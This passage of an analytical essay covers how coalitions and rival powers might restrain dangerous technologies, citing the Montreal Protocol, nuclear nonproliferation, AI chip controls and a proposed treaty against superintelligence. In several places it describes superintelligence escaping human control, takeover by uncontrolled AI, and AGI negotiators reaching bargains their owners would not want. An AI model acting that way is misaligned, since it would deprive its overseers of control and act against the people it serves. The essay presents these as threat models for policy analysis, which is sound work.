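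Planning can make matters worse, though. A government that sees its rivals advancing faster may knowingly accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Its leaders may also face little of the danger themselves. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, a president who serves ten years has a 95 percent chance of leaving office before any disaster, after ten years of faster growth. Viruses in the same well are usually close relatives, so their interests diverge much less.

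Governments also have to estimate h. If twenty of them make honest but different estimates, the most optimistic will tend to adopt the technology first, and its estimate is probably too low. When failure is local, the others can learn from its mistake.

### Restraint as an explanation of the silent sky

Some scientists have taken the claim that reckless actors destroy themselves and applied it to the whole galaxy. They start from the Fermi paradox, which is that nobody has found any sign of another technological civilisation, even though at least one should have reached us by now if they are common. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites estimates that one civilisation could spread across the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is far older, at about 10 billion years.

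In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that surviving civilisations must be restrained, because a species with weapons that could destroy it either learns to control its aggression or dies. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that any advanced civilisation would fill the galaxy with self-copying probes, so the lack of probes meant there were no such civilisations. Sagan and Newman replied that prudent civilisations would refuse to build machines that could multiply out of control, which would explain the lack of probes.

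Haqq-Misra and Baum attribute collapse to growth rather than weapons. In their "Sustainability Solution", civilisations that grow exponentially exhaust their resources and collapse, while slower-growing ones survive but haven't had time to reach us. They note that human societies have followed both patterns, and that the !Kung San of the Kalahari, for example, never expanded exponentially. They conclude only that the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilisations makes it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to grow more slowly. The limit might apply only after a civilisation has filled its solar system, or lasting exponential growth might be possible even though nobody has achieved it.

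Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism based on cities, whose total energy use grows faster than their population. If N is the population and β is about 1.2, some measures of a city's activity rise in proportion to N^β. In the growth equation that follows, demand becomes infinite in a finite time unless a major innovation resets the process. The time available before each new innovation is proportional to

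1 / N^(β − 1)

A thousandfold increase in population therefore makes the deadlines come about four times as often. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected like one global city will eventually miss a deadline and collapse, unless it first gives up unlimited growth, which they call "homeostatic awakening". Their small examples are the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, although that reduction left every major power armed. They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their idea.

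Jackson and Criado-Perez doubt that the behaviour of cities reveals much about civilisations. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, crime scales with population with an exponent of about 0.87, so larger cities have less crime per person. They also argue that collapses such as Angkor's were local, that neighbours reused much of what was left, and that governments can learn from failures elsewhere.

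All these explanations are weak because nobody has observed another civilisation, restrained or ruined. Life may just be rare. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that probes up to ten metres across could be in the solar system unnoticed. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) summarises the sustainability explanation as saying that civilisations either destroy themselves before we can detect them or are too busy saving their planets to be conspicuous. Telescopes can't yet distinguish those two histories, and the first would not be evidence that any civilisation has learned restraint.

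Restraint would also have to be nearly universal to explain the galaxy's silence. If the galaxy had produced 1,000 civilisations and each had a 99 percent chance of never expanding, the chance that none expanded would be about one in 23,000. For an even chance that none expanded, each would need about a 99.93 percent chance of never expanding. Self-destruction explains the silence only if it usually happens before civilisations settle other stars, because colonies light years apart have largely independent fates and can resettle those that are destroyed.

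### What a record of survival can show

The fact that a dangerous technology hasn't destroyed the world yet is weak evidence that it is safe, though people often cite it in the technology's defence. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, which is a short record for a rare disaster. A technology with a 1 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation would have a 45 percent chance of not ending it in eighty years. Even at 3.7 percent a year, that chance would be one in twenty.

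Survivors also see a biased record. Imagine 100 planets with a perfectly safe technology and 100 with one that has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. After eighty years, people remain on all of the safe planets and about 45 of the dangerous ones, and none of these survivors has seen a catastrophe. A survivor who initially put the chance that her technology was safe at 50 percent could raise it to only 69 percent under the ordinary rules of probability. Philosophers disagree about whether she may raise it even that much, since she could not have lived to observe a catastrophe. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this kind of bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

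Local disasters leave much better evidence because neighbours survive to record them. If 100 separate states had each used a technology for eighty years and none had destroyed itself, an annual risk of self-destruction above about 0.04 percent would be hard to believe. When one failure would kill everyone, people have to learn from smaller accidents and near misses. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The AI incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 are useful in the same way. Engineers can use them to learn how a system fails, but estimating how often such a failure would have become a catastrophe is much harder.

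## Coalitions that enforce restraint on outsiders

A state that fears a technology whose failure could kill everyone has to stop others from using it, and few states are strong enough to do this alone. A coalition might be able to, even if many states don't join, because its members can make adoption less attractive to outsiders. They can tax an adopter's exports, refuse to sell it parts, bomb its factories, or protect the states that hold back.

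An outsider that cares only about its own interests will hold back if

gain from the technology < trade penalties + value of the supplies and protection it would lose + expected losses from attack

If engines would add 8 percent to Lowland's income and its neighbours could impose losses of 10 percent, Lowland would do better without engines, even if it saw no danger in them. But the threat will deter Lowland only if it believes its neighbours will carry it out, which may hurt them too.

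### Why agreements without penalties stay small

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple model to show how this limits what treaties can achieve. Identical countries choose whether to cooperate, for example by giving up a polluting chemical. Cooperation costs a country c, and each country that cooperates adds d to the payoff of every country, including its own. In the simplest version, if z countries cooperate, then

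payoff of a country that cooperates = d × z − c

payoff of a country that free-rides = d × z

Because c is larger than d, every country is tempted to free-ride. In the model, the other countries can punish a free-rider only by no longer cooperating themselves.

Let c be 10 and d be 4. With three countries, each gains 2 when all of them cooperate. If one leaves, the remaining two would lose 2 each by carrying on, so they stop and the deserter ends up with nothing. With ten countries, each gains 30. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 26 each by carrying on, so they don't stop. The deserter gets 36 and has no reason to come back.

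Full cooperation therefore lasts only if there are at most c/d + 1 countries, and it is worth having only if there are more than c/d. If c is 10, 200 countries can sustain it only if d is no more than about 0.05, and each country's net gain is then also about 0.05. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

Restraint in a competitive technology is even harder to maintain than a pollution treaty. A country that leaves the treaty saves money, but one that leaves a ban on engines also gains power over the countries that keep the ban.

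### A climate club with tariffs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to change these payoffs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, imagines a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions:

| Carbon price, dollars a ton | No tariff | With a tariff |
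|---|---|---|
| 12.50 or 25 | Nobody joins | 2 to 3 percent is enough for full cooperation |
| 50 | Nobody joins | 5 percent achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gains |
| 100 | Nobody joins | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

Suppose the price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. As an outsider it would lose $15.6 billion in trade, while as a member it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing the countries still outside. The gain from taxing outsiders shrinks as more countries join, but the loss from staying out remains.

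Unlike most sanctions, Nordhaus's tariffs don't hurt the countries that impose them, because a small tariff lowers the price that foreign sellers can charge. The club's members therefore want to carry out their threat, whereas Barrett's ten countries did not want to carry out theirs.

The club fails at $100 a ton because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same. The problem is worse for a technology that speeds up growth. If tariffs cost Lowland 5 percent of its income and engines let it grow one percentage point a year faster, the engines make up for the tariffs in about five years, and Lowland's gain keeps growing after that. A coalition would have to keep raising the penalty or stop Lowland from getting engines.

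Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and he proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that retaliation could destabilise small coalitions, so a club would be most at risk in its early years. According to Eichner and Pethig (2015), an embargo may be ineffective or counterproductive, and in some cases where it would hold an agreement together, the threat is not credible. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that tying trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A club may therefore never start, even if every country would join one that already existed.

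A coalition could also ask less of outsiders. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier of countries, which avoid the tariff by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. In his model, the United States and the European Union alone form the first tier, and global emissions fall by a third of the ideal amount. Partial restraint makes sense for carbon because each ton does a little harm, but it would be of little use against a technology that could cause disaster through a single failure.

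### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the part of the treaty on trade with outsiders, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that members stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members in 1993 and agreed to stop importing products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the treaty, members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics, even if no CFCs remained in them.

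This last provision seems to have mattered most to South Korea, which could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 and risked losing its American and European customers if it stayed out. It joined in 1992, a year before the members dropped the idea of banning such goods, because experts advised that finding traces of CFCs in them would cost far more than it was worth.

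Penalties did not persuade everyone. India and China made it clear that they would join only if rich countries helped to pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. Membership rose quickly and had reached 163 countries by 1997. (Nordhaus warns that payments can destabilise a coalition, because any majority can vote itself a larger share, but the ozone fund did not have this effect.)

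The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the money. Each new member reduced the market open to non-members, so the penalties grew stronger as the treaty spread. According to Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim had been to gain members or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to other advantages the treaty had: scientific consensus, reasonable substitutes, and benefits large enough that some influential states had reason to act alone. CFCs were therefore much easier to give up than electricity or AGI would be. The treaty shows that trade penalties can bring the remaining states into a coalition when restraint requires fairly little sacrifice, but it is weak evidence about technologies that bring a large advantage.

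### Suppliers and protectors

Nuclear weapons are a harder test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many other states could have built them. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, but has no bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

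The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. India never joined. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions.

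Supplier controls made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers also made an exception to their own rules in 2008, when, at American urging, they allowed nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

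The United States offered protection as well as making threats. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s after Washington withdrew some of its troops. When it tried to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, American officials warned that it might lose both its alliance and the financing for its reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976, and American troops are still there. The bargain is demanding for the protector, which has to keep its promise believable for as long as the restraint lasts. In recent polls, about 70 percent of South Koreans have said they want their own bomb.

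### What Ukraine gave up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling in return for reactor fuel and other compensation. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to send troops. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

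The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia from attacking Ukraine. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give them up, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it and that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

However, officers in Moscow controlled the launch codes for the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine would have had to take over the weapons, learn to maintain them and build replacements while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the West opposed the attempt. It therefore gave up only the chance to build a working deterrent. That chance may still have been worth more than the promises Ukraine got in return, and nobody can know whether Russia would have attacked before Ukraine finished.

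When a coalition breaks its promise to a state that gave up a technology, other states have less reason to trust similar offers. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons.

### Bombing a weapons programme

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and denied wanting a bomb, but it had enriched uranium well beyond what its power reactors needed. The Pentagon estimated in July that the attacks had set the programme back one to two years.

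The attacks also made it harder to find out what Iran was doing. Before the war, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. International inspectors could no longer verify where this material was, and Iran suspended its cooperation with them in July.

Israel's earlier attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, in 1981, may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction until then, and that Saddam Hussein responded to the attack with a larger, secret one. Force also works badly against a state that can hit back. American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

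### Policing a technology that the coalition has given up

The states that did the most to enforce nuclear restraint kept their own nuclear weapons. Other governments resent the double standard, and India cited it as a reason not to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a nuclear-armed enforcer has less to fear if another state secretly builds nuclear weapons. A coalition that had given up its own could lose its ability to enforce anything as soon as one state secretly built a few.

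Enforcers don't always need the technology they are policing. American aircraft attacked Iran with conventional bombs, and customs officers can stop a shipment of centrifuge parts without owning a warhead. A coalition of villages with no engines could burn down a half-built engine works, although it could not defeat an army with hundreds of engines. So what matters is whether the coalition acts in time:

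time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the cheat needs to finish

If inspectors take six months to notice that a cheat is building a bomb and governments argue for another six, the coalition still has a year to act when the bomb takes two years to build, but it is too late when the bomb takes only three months.

The coalition can improve its chances by restricting an earlier stage of production, so that a cheat has more steps left to complete. It can also keep a small stock of the technology under joint control, if its members trust the guards. But detection can fail for decades, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a coalition with no other deterrent could not withstand such a failure.

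### Controls on AI chips

Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the best chips and chip-making equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands, home of the only company that sells the most advanced chip-printing machines, later added their own controls.

These controls resemble the nuclear suppliers' rules, except that the enforcers are developing the technology quickly themselves. The controls slow a rival without restraining AI as a whole. Unlike Nordhaus's tariffs, they also cost the enforcer's own companies money, which gives those companies a constant reason to press for looser rules. The chip designer Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025 after the United States restricted a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. That December,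 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China a better chip, with the American government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that encouraged China to develop its own chips. Smugglers have evaded them. Supporters, including Amodei, reply that China still has far less computing power than it would with free access. Both claims may be true. If so, the controls give the coalition leverage for a few years, and it will not regain that leverage afterward.

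### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to use that leverage to stop the technology everywhere. It fears that superintelligence, AI much cleverer than people at every mental task, would escape human control and kill everyone. A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium. The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition and bring in nearly every other state.

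They argue that a smaller effort would not last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its peak speed, would take roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit.

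Better methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. The draft therefore restricts research too. Inspectors would interview the researchers able to do such work, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would also protect whistleblowers.

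States outside the coalition would get no advanced chips or chip-making equipment. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers.

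They answer the last objection by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Some critics would rather pause briefly and let AI systems work out how to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough to do this. Others would rely on defences against misuse, but an attacker may succeed if those defences lag even briefly.

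The hardest problem is how quickly a member could break out. The coalition would keep its chips to run existing AI, so a member that threw out the inspectors could start a forbidden training run at once and might finish it within months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend this to a decade or more, but they think this would be too difficult politically, so they rely on inspection and the will to act. China and the United States would also be policing each other, and no stronger power could step in if they fell out.

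### Sabotage, pacing and talks

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose enforcement without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage. The paper calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and combines it with tight control of chips to keep AI weapons away from terrorists.

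No state has to give up AI under this plan, so the enforcers keep the means to enforce it. The main drawback is the risk of war. Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival was close to dominance, since a breakthrough in software might not be visible from outside, or that it could destroy a project with copies in many places. Even so, a fair chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might be enough to bring a government to negotiate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, also from MIRI, lists how likely such a sabotage regime is, and how to make it more stable, as open research questions.

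The industry's own proposals are milder. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators can show whether a company keeps its word, which makes its rivals more willing to slow down, but they have no power over a company that doesn't admit them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break competition law unless a government approved it. Barrett expects voluntary agreements like this, without penalties, to attract few members or require little of them.

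Only governments could add the penalties. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Neither limits what anyone may build, and Trump said the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Such talks can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later. In 1968, however, a state that wanted a bomb still needed years to build a reactor or an enrichment plant, which gave negotiators time that those working on AI may not have.

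## Restraint among rival powers after AGI

A coalition can threaten weaker outsiders, but nobody can threaten its strongest members in the same way. Suppose the United States and China both had AGI and promised each other to forgo something more dangerous, such as AI that redesigns itself without human approval. Their restraint would last only if both preferred keeping the promise to breaking it, or if they had made breaking it impossible.

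### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom doubts that separate powers can restrain themselves for long. He fears that agents that work without pause or pleasure could outcompete everyone else, and he considers two remedies. A society could try to stop such agents from arising, but some people would already choose to live that way, and nobody can foresee everything that learning and enhancement will do to a mind. Preventing every unwelcome change might require a completely static society. A society could instead change which agents prosper, for example by taxing the ruthlessly efficient ones and subsidising those that leave room for friendship and play.

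A single country could use taxes and subsidies in this way inside its borders. Upland's assembly could legalise engines, tax the villages that used them, and pay the others until both kinds of village grew equally fast. But Upland as a whole would still grow more slowly than Lowland, so selection between the two states would favour Lowland. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can adopt policies that reduce its output without being outcompeted. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

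Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a moral code could be one. In *What is a Singleton?*, he imagines a code whose followers are required to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect violations, the rest may join out of self-interest. Suppose a country loses 10 units of benefit by following the code, and gains 25 from other followers' favourable treatment if everyone follows it, and proportionally less if fewer do. A country then benefits from joining once more than 40 percent of the others have joined. Below that share, followers do better by leaving, and the code dies out. The code would also have little influence on a power whose machines made nearly everything it wanted, because such a power would lose little without its neighbours' favour.

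If a lasting alliance counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can restrain competition is nearly the same as the claim that only a lasting agreement can. That leaves open whether rival powers could make and keep such an agreement.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage. His example of coordination without a single authority is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably easy because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was.

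Suppose that competition will decide the future unless at least one of the three conditions holds. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

For example, if each condition has a 50 percent chance of being absent once the earlier ones are absent, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The true chance could be higher, because a world government might fail to use its power, or use it badly. Assadi notes that the bound also has to account for human extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If there were a 20 percent chance of one of these happening first, the bound would fall to 10 percent.

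Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires very confident beliefs about what will happen. The formula supports this less strongly than he suggests. Someone who gives each condition a 78 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are absent, gets a bound of only about 1 percent, and 78 percent is not extreme confidence. A low bound doesn't show that the danger is small, though. The formula applies to the overall direction of the future, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular ban will fail. For example, a ban on a technology with a good substitute might last even if none of the three conditions held.

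### When two rivals keep a bargain

A repeated game shows when coordination can work without an enforcer. In each round, two powers choose whether to show restraint or defect. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5. Each power shows restraint until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is lower for impatient governments and for those that expect to lose office soon.

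Keeping the bargain forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

d ≥ 0.5

So fairly modest patience is enough, because the cheat gains 2 once and loses 2 in every round afterwards.

This assumes that the other side can always retaliate. Suppose instead that defection has a probability p of giving the cheat a permanent lead worth 5 a round. The condition becomes

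d × (1 − p) ≥ 0.5

| Chance that cheating brings a permanent lead | Smallest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent | 0.56 |
| 25 percent | 0.67 |
| 40 percent | 0.83 |
| 50 percent or more | None |

Once p reaches one half, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. At one half, a government that cheats can expect an average of 3 in every later round, the same as from restraint, and it keeps the extra 2 from the first round. Above one half, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government cares more about a lasting lead.

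Mistrust can end the bargain sooner. Suppose d is 0.9 and p is 0.4, so that powers that trust each other would still restrain themselves. Suppose also that a power gets nothing in a round when it restrains itself and its rival cheats, and nothing ever again if the rival gains a permanent lead. If both cheat at once, neither gains a lead. A power would then do better to cheat if it thought there was more than a 26 percent chance that its rival was about to. If p were only 0.25, that threshold would be 68 percent.

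Slow detection also weakens restraint, because a round lasts as long as cheating goes unpunished. If a government values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's, and cheating can't bring a permanent lead, restraint holds as long as the other side notices and responds within about six and a half years. If cheating has a 25 percent chance of bringing a permanent lead, the other side has to respond within about four years.

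These payoffs are invented, and real governments disagree about the actual ones. If both believed that cheating alone was worth less than 3, because the technology might kill its owner too, neither would want to cheat or need to threaten the other. If one cared only about growth, it might value mutual restraint at almost nothing, and then no discount factor would sustain restraint.

### What makes a lead permanent

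The value of p depends on whether a leader can disable its rival before the rival can defend itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this question in a draft paper about competing AI systems. The first system to become powerful wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time

where attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare a decisive attack, lag is how far behind its rival is, and defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare once it has caught up. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60, attack time 6 and defence time 3, in the same unit, and the leader is practically certain to win. In another, the lag is 15, attack time 30 and defence time 3, and the leader's chance is about 0.3 percent. The model assumes that the leader will attack as soon as it can, which is a harsh assumption to make about a government.

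If two rival powers promise not to build a technology but are equally prepared to build it, a power that keeps its promise falls behind a cheat only by the time it takes to notice the cheating. Suppose that building the technology takes two years and Upland discovers Lowland's secret project after a month. If Upland starts at once, it finishes a month after Lowland. The gap would also be a month if both needed only three months to build it, but Upland would have much less time to persuade or stop Lowland. A month also matters more when growth is very fast. To stay equally prepared, the two powers could agree to keep equal teams of engineers and equal stocks of computers, though the arrangement would fail if one of them secretly had more.

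AGI might also change the balance between attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research on cyberattacks in which the balance depends on how much each side spends. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. If both spend enough to find nearly every flaw, the defender can repair them. Two rich powers with AGI might therefore be safer from each other's cyberattacks than states are today, but poorer states might remain exposed.

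### Checking the other side's promise

Inspection gives a cheating state less time before it is caught and eases the suspicion that leads otherwise honest governments to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that extreme shared risks have led rivals to cooperate before, but that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. It sets out six layers of verification that could make up for one another's weaknesses. If six independent checks each had a 30 percent chance a year of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 88 percent chance. A single trick that defeated all six would remove almost all of that protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could check each other and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading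 the checks.

Governments also have honest reasons to keep secrets. Assadi gives the example of a state that wants to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but can't show where its missiles are without helping an enemy destroy them. In cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Similar methods might let a government prove that it isn't training a forbidden model without handing over its other models. AGI could help design such methods, and it could examine far more evidence than human inspectors can.

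The same abilities would also help a party cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead before its owner got credit for dismantling it, but the entrants had to hide a flaw in it from expert judges who read the code. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but two sides can still misunderstand what a correct program does.

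American and Chinese officials have so far agreed only on much simpler exchanges. They announced a dialogue in September 2026 and were due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods would not show either government whether the other had a secret project, but it would give officials a start on designing inspections.

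### Promises that are hard to break

Rival states might go to war even if they had perfect information. Suppose two states agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over disputed territory. They could avoid the war by dividing the territory in that proportion. But the first state would then be stronger and might demand the rest, so the second may prefer to fight now. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi calls this a commitment problem and reviews several ways technology might solve it.

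One way to sustain restraint is to have each power deposit a large sum in advance, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed this for climate treaties. In the repeated game, with d at 0.9 and an even chance that cheating brings a permanent lead, a deposit worth 2 is enough to make restraint hold. If cheating is certain to bring a permanent lead, the deposit has to be worth 20, nearly seven rounds of the payoff from mutual restraint. A power that dominated the world could also take its money back from whoever was holding it. Deposits therefore help most when the temptation to cheat is moderate.

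Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build machines, which Assadi calls "treaty bots", to enforce an agreement. The bots might monitor data centres and shut down any where they found forbidden work. Each side would have to trust machines that the other had helped to design, and the winning entry in the programming contest shows how hard that would be. The machines would also need enough power to overcome a government that wanted to stop them, so the two powers would have created something close to a singleton.

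Governments could also assign AGI systems to uphold an agreement. Agreements between governments often fail because rulers die or lose office and their successors want something else. AGI systems need not age, and engineers could reset one whose goals had drifted. If each of two governments had a 2 percent chance a year of abandoning a treaty, it would have an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AGI officials reduced each chance to one in 10,000, it would have an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years. This arrangement requires developers to know how to give AI a lasting goal. It would also preserve the treaty's mistakes, and anyone allowed to reset the systems could try to change their goals.

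Some writers expect AGI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and alter themselves to make promises binding. Assadi is unconvinced, because if future systems resemble today's, their behaviour will come from vast numbers of learned parameters that they may understand no better than people understand their own brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception, and the contest supports his caution. If he is wrong, two powers that let their AGI systems negotiate might solve problems that diplomats have failed to solve for centuries, but the systems might also reach bargains with each other that their owners would not have wanted.

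Greater wealth could also make bargains easier. If additional wealth matters much less to a ruler who is already rich, he has less reason to risk what he has. But if his neighbour is richer too, he has more to gain by attacking. And a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals, rather than to be rich, is no more satisfied when everyone's income doubles.

### Competition inside each power

An agreement between governments is safe only while the governments want what their people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that advanced AI could make these aims diverge without any sudden takeover. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and obedient officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police. If machines supplied the revenue and did these jobs, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Oil states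 are a partial example, because rulers who live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

Competition between states speeds up the change. A government that relies on people for defence, planning and regulation may fall behind one that gives these jobs to AI. Firms face similar pressure, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying for looser rules. Protecting people in one area may also make them more vulnerable in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend less on employers but would rely on the state for everything they bought.

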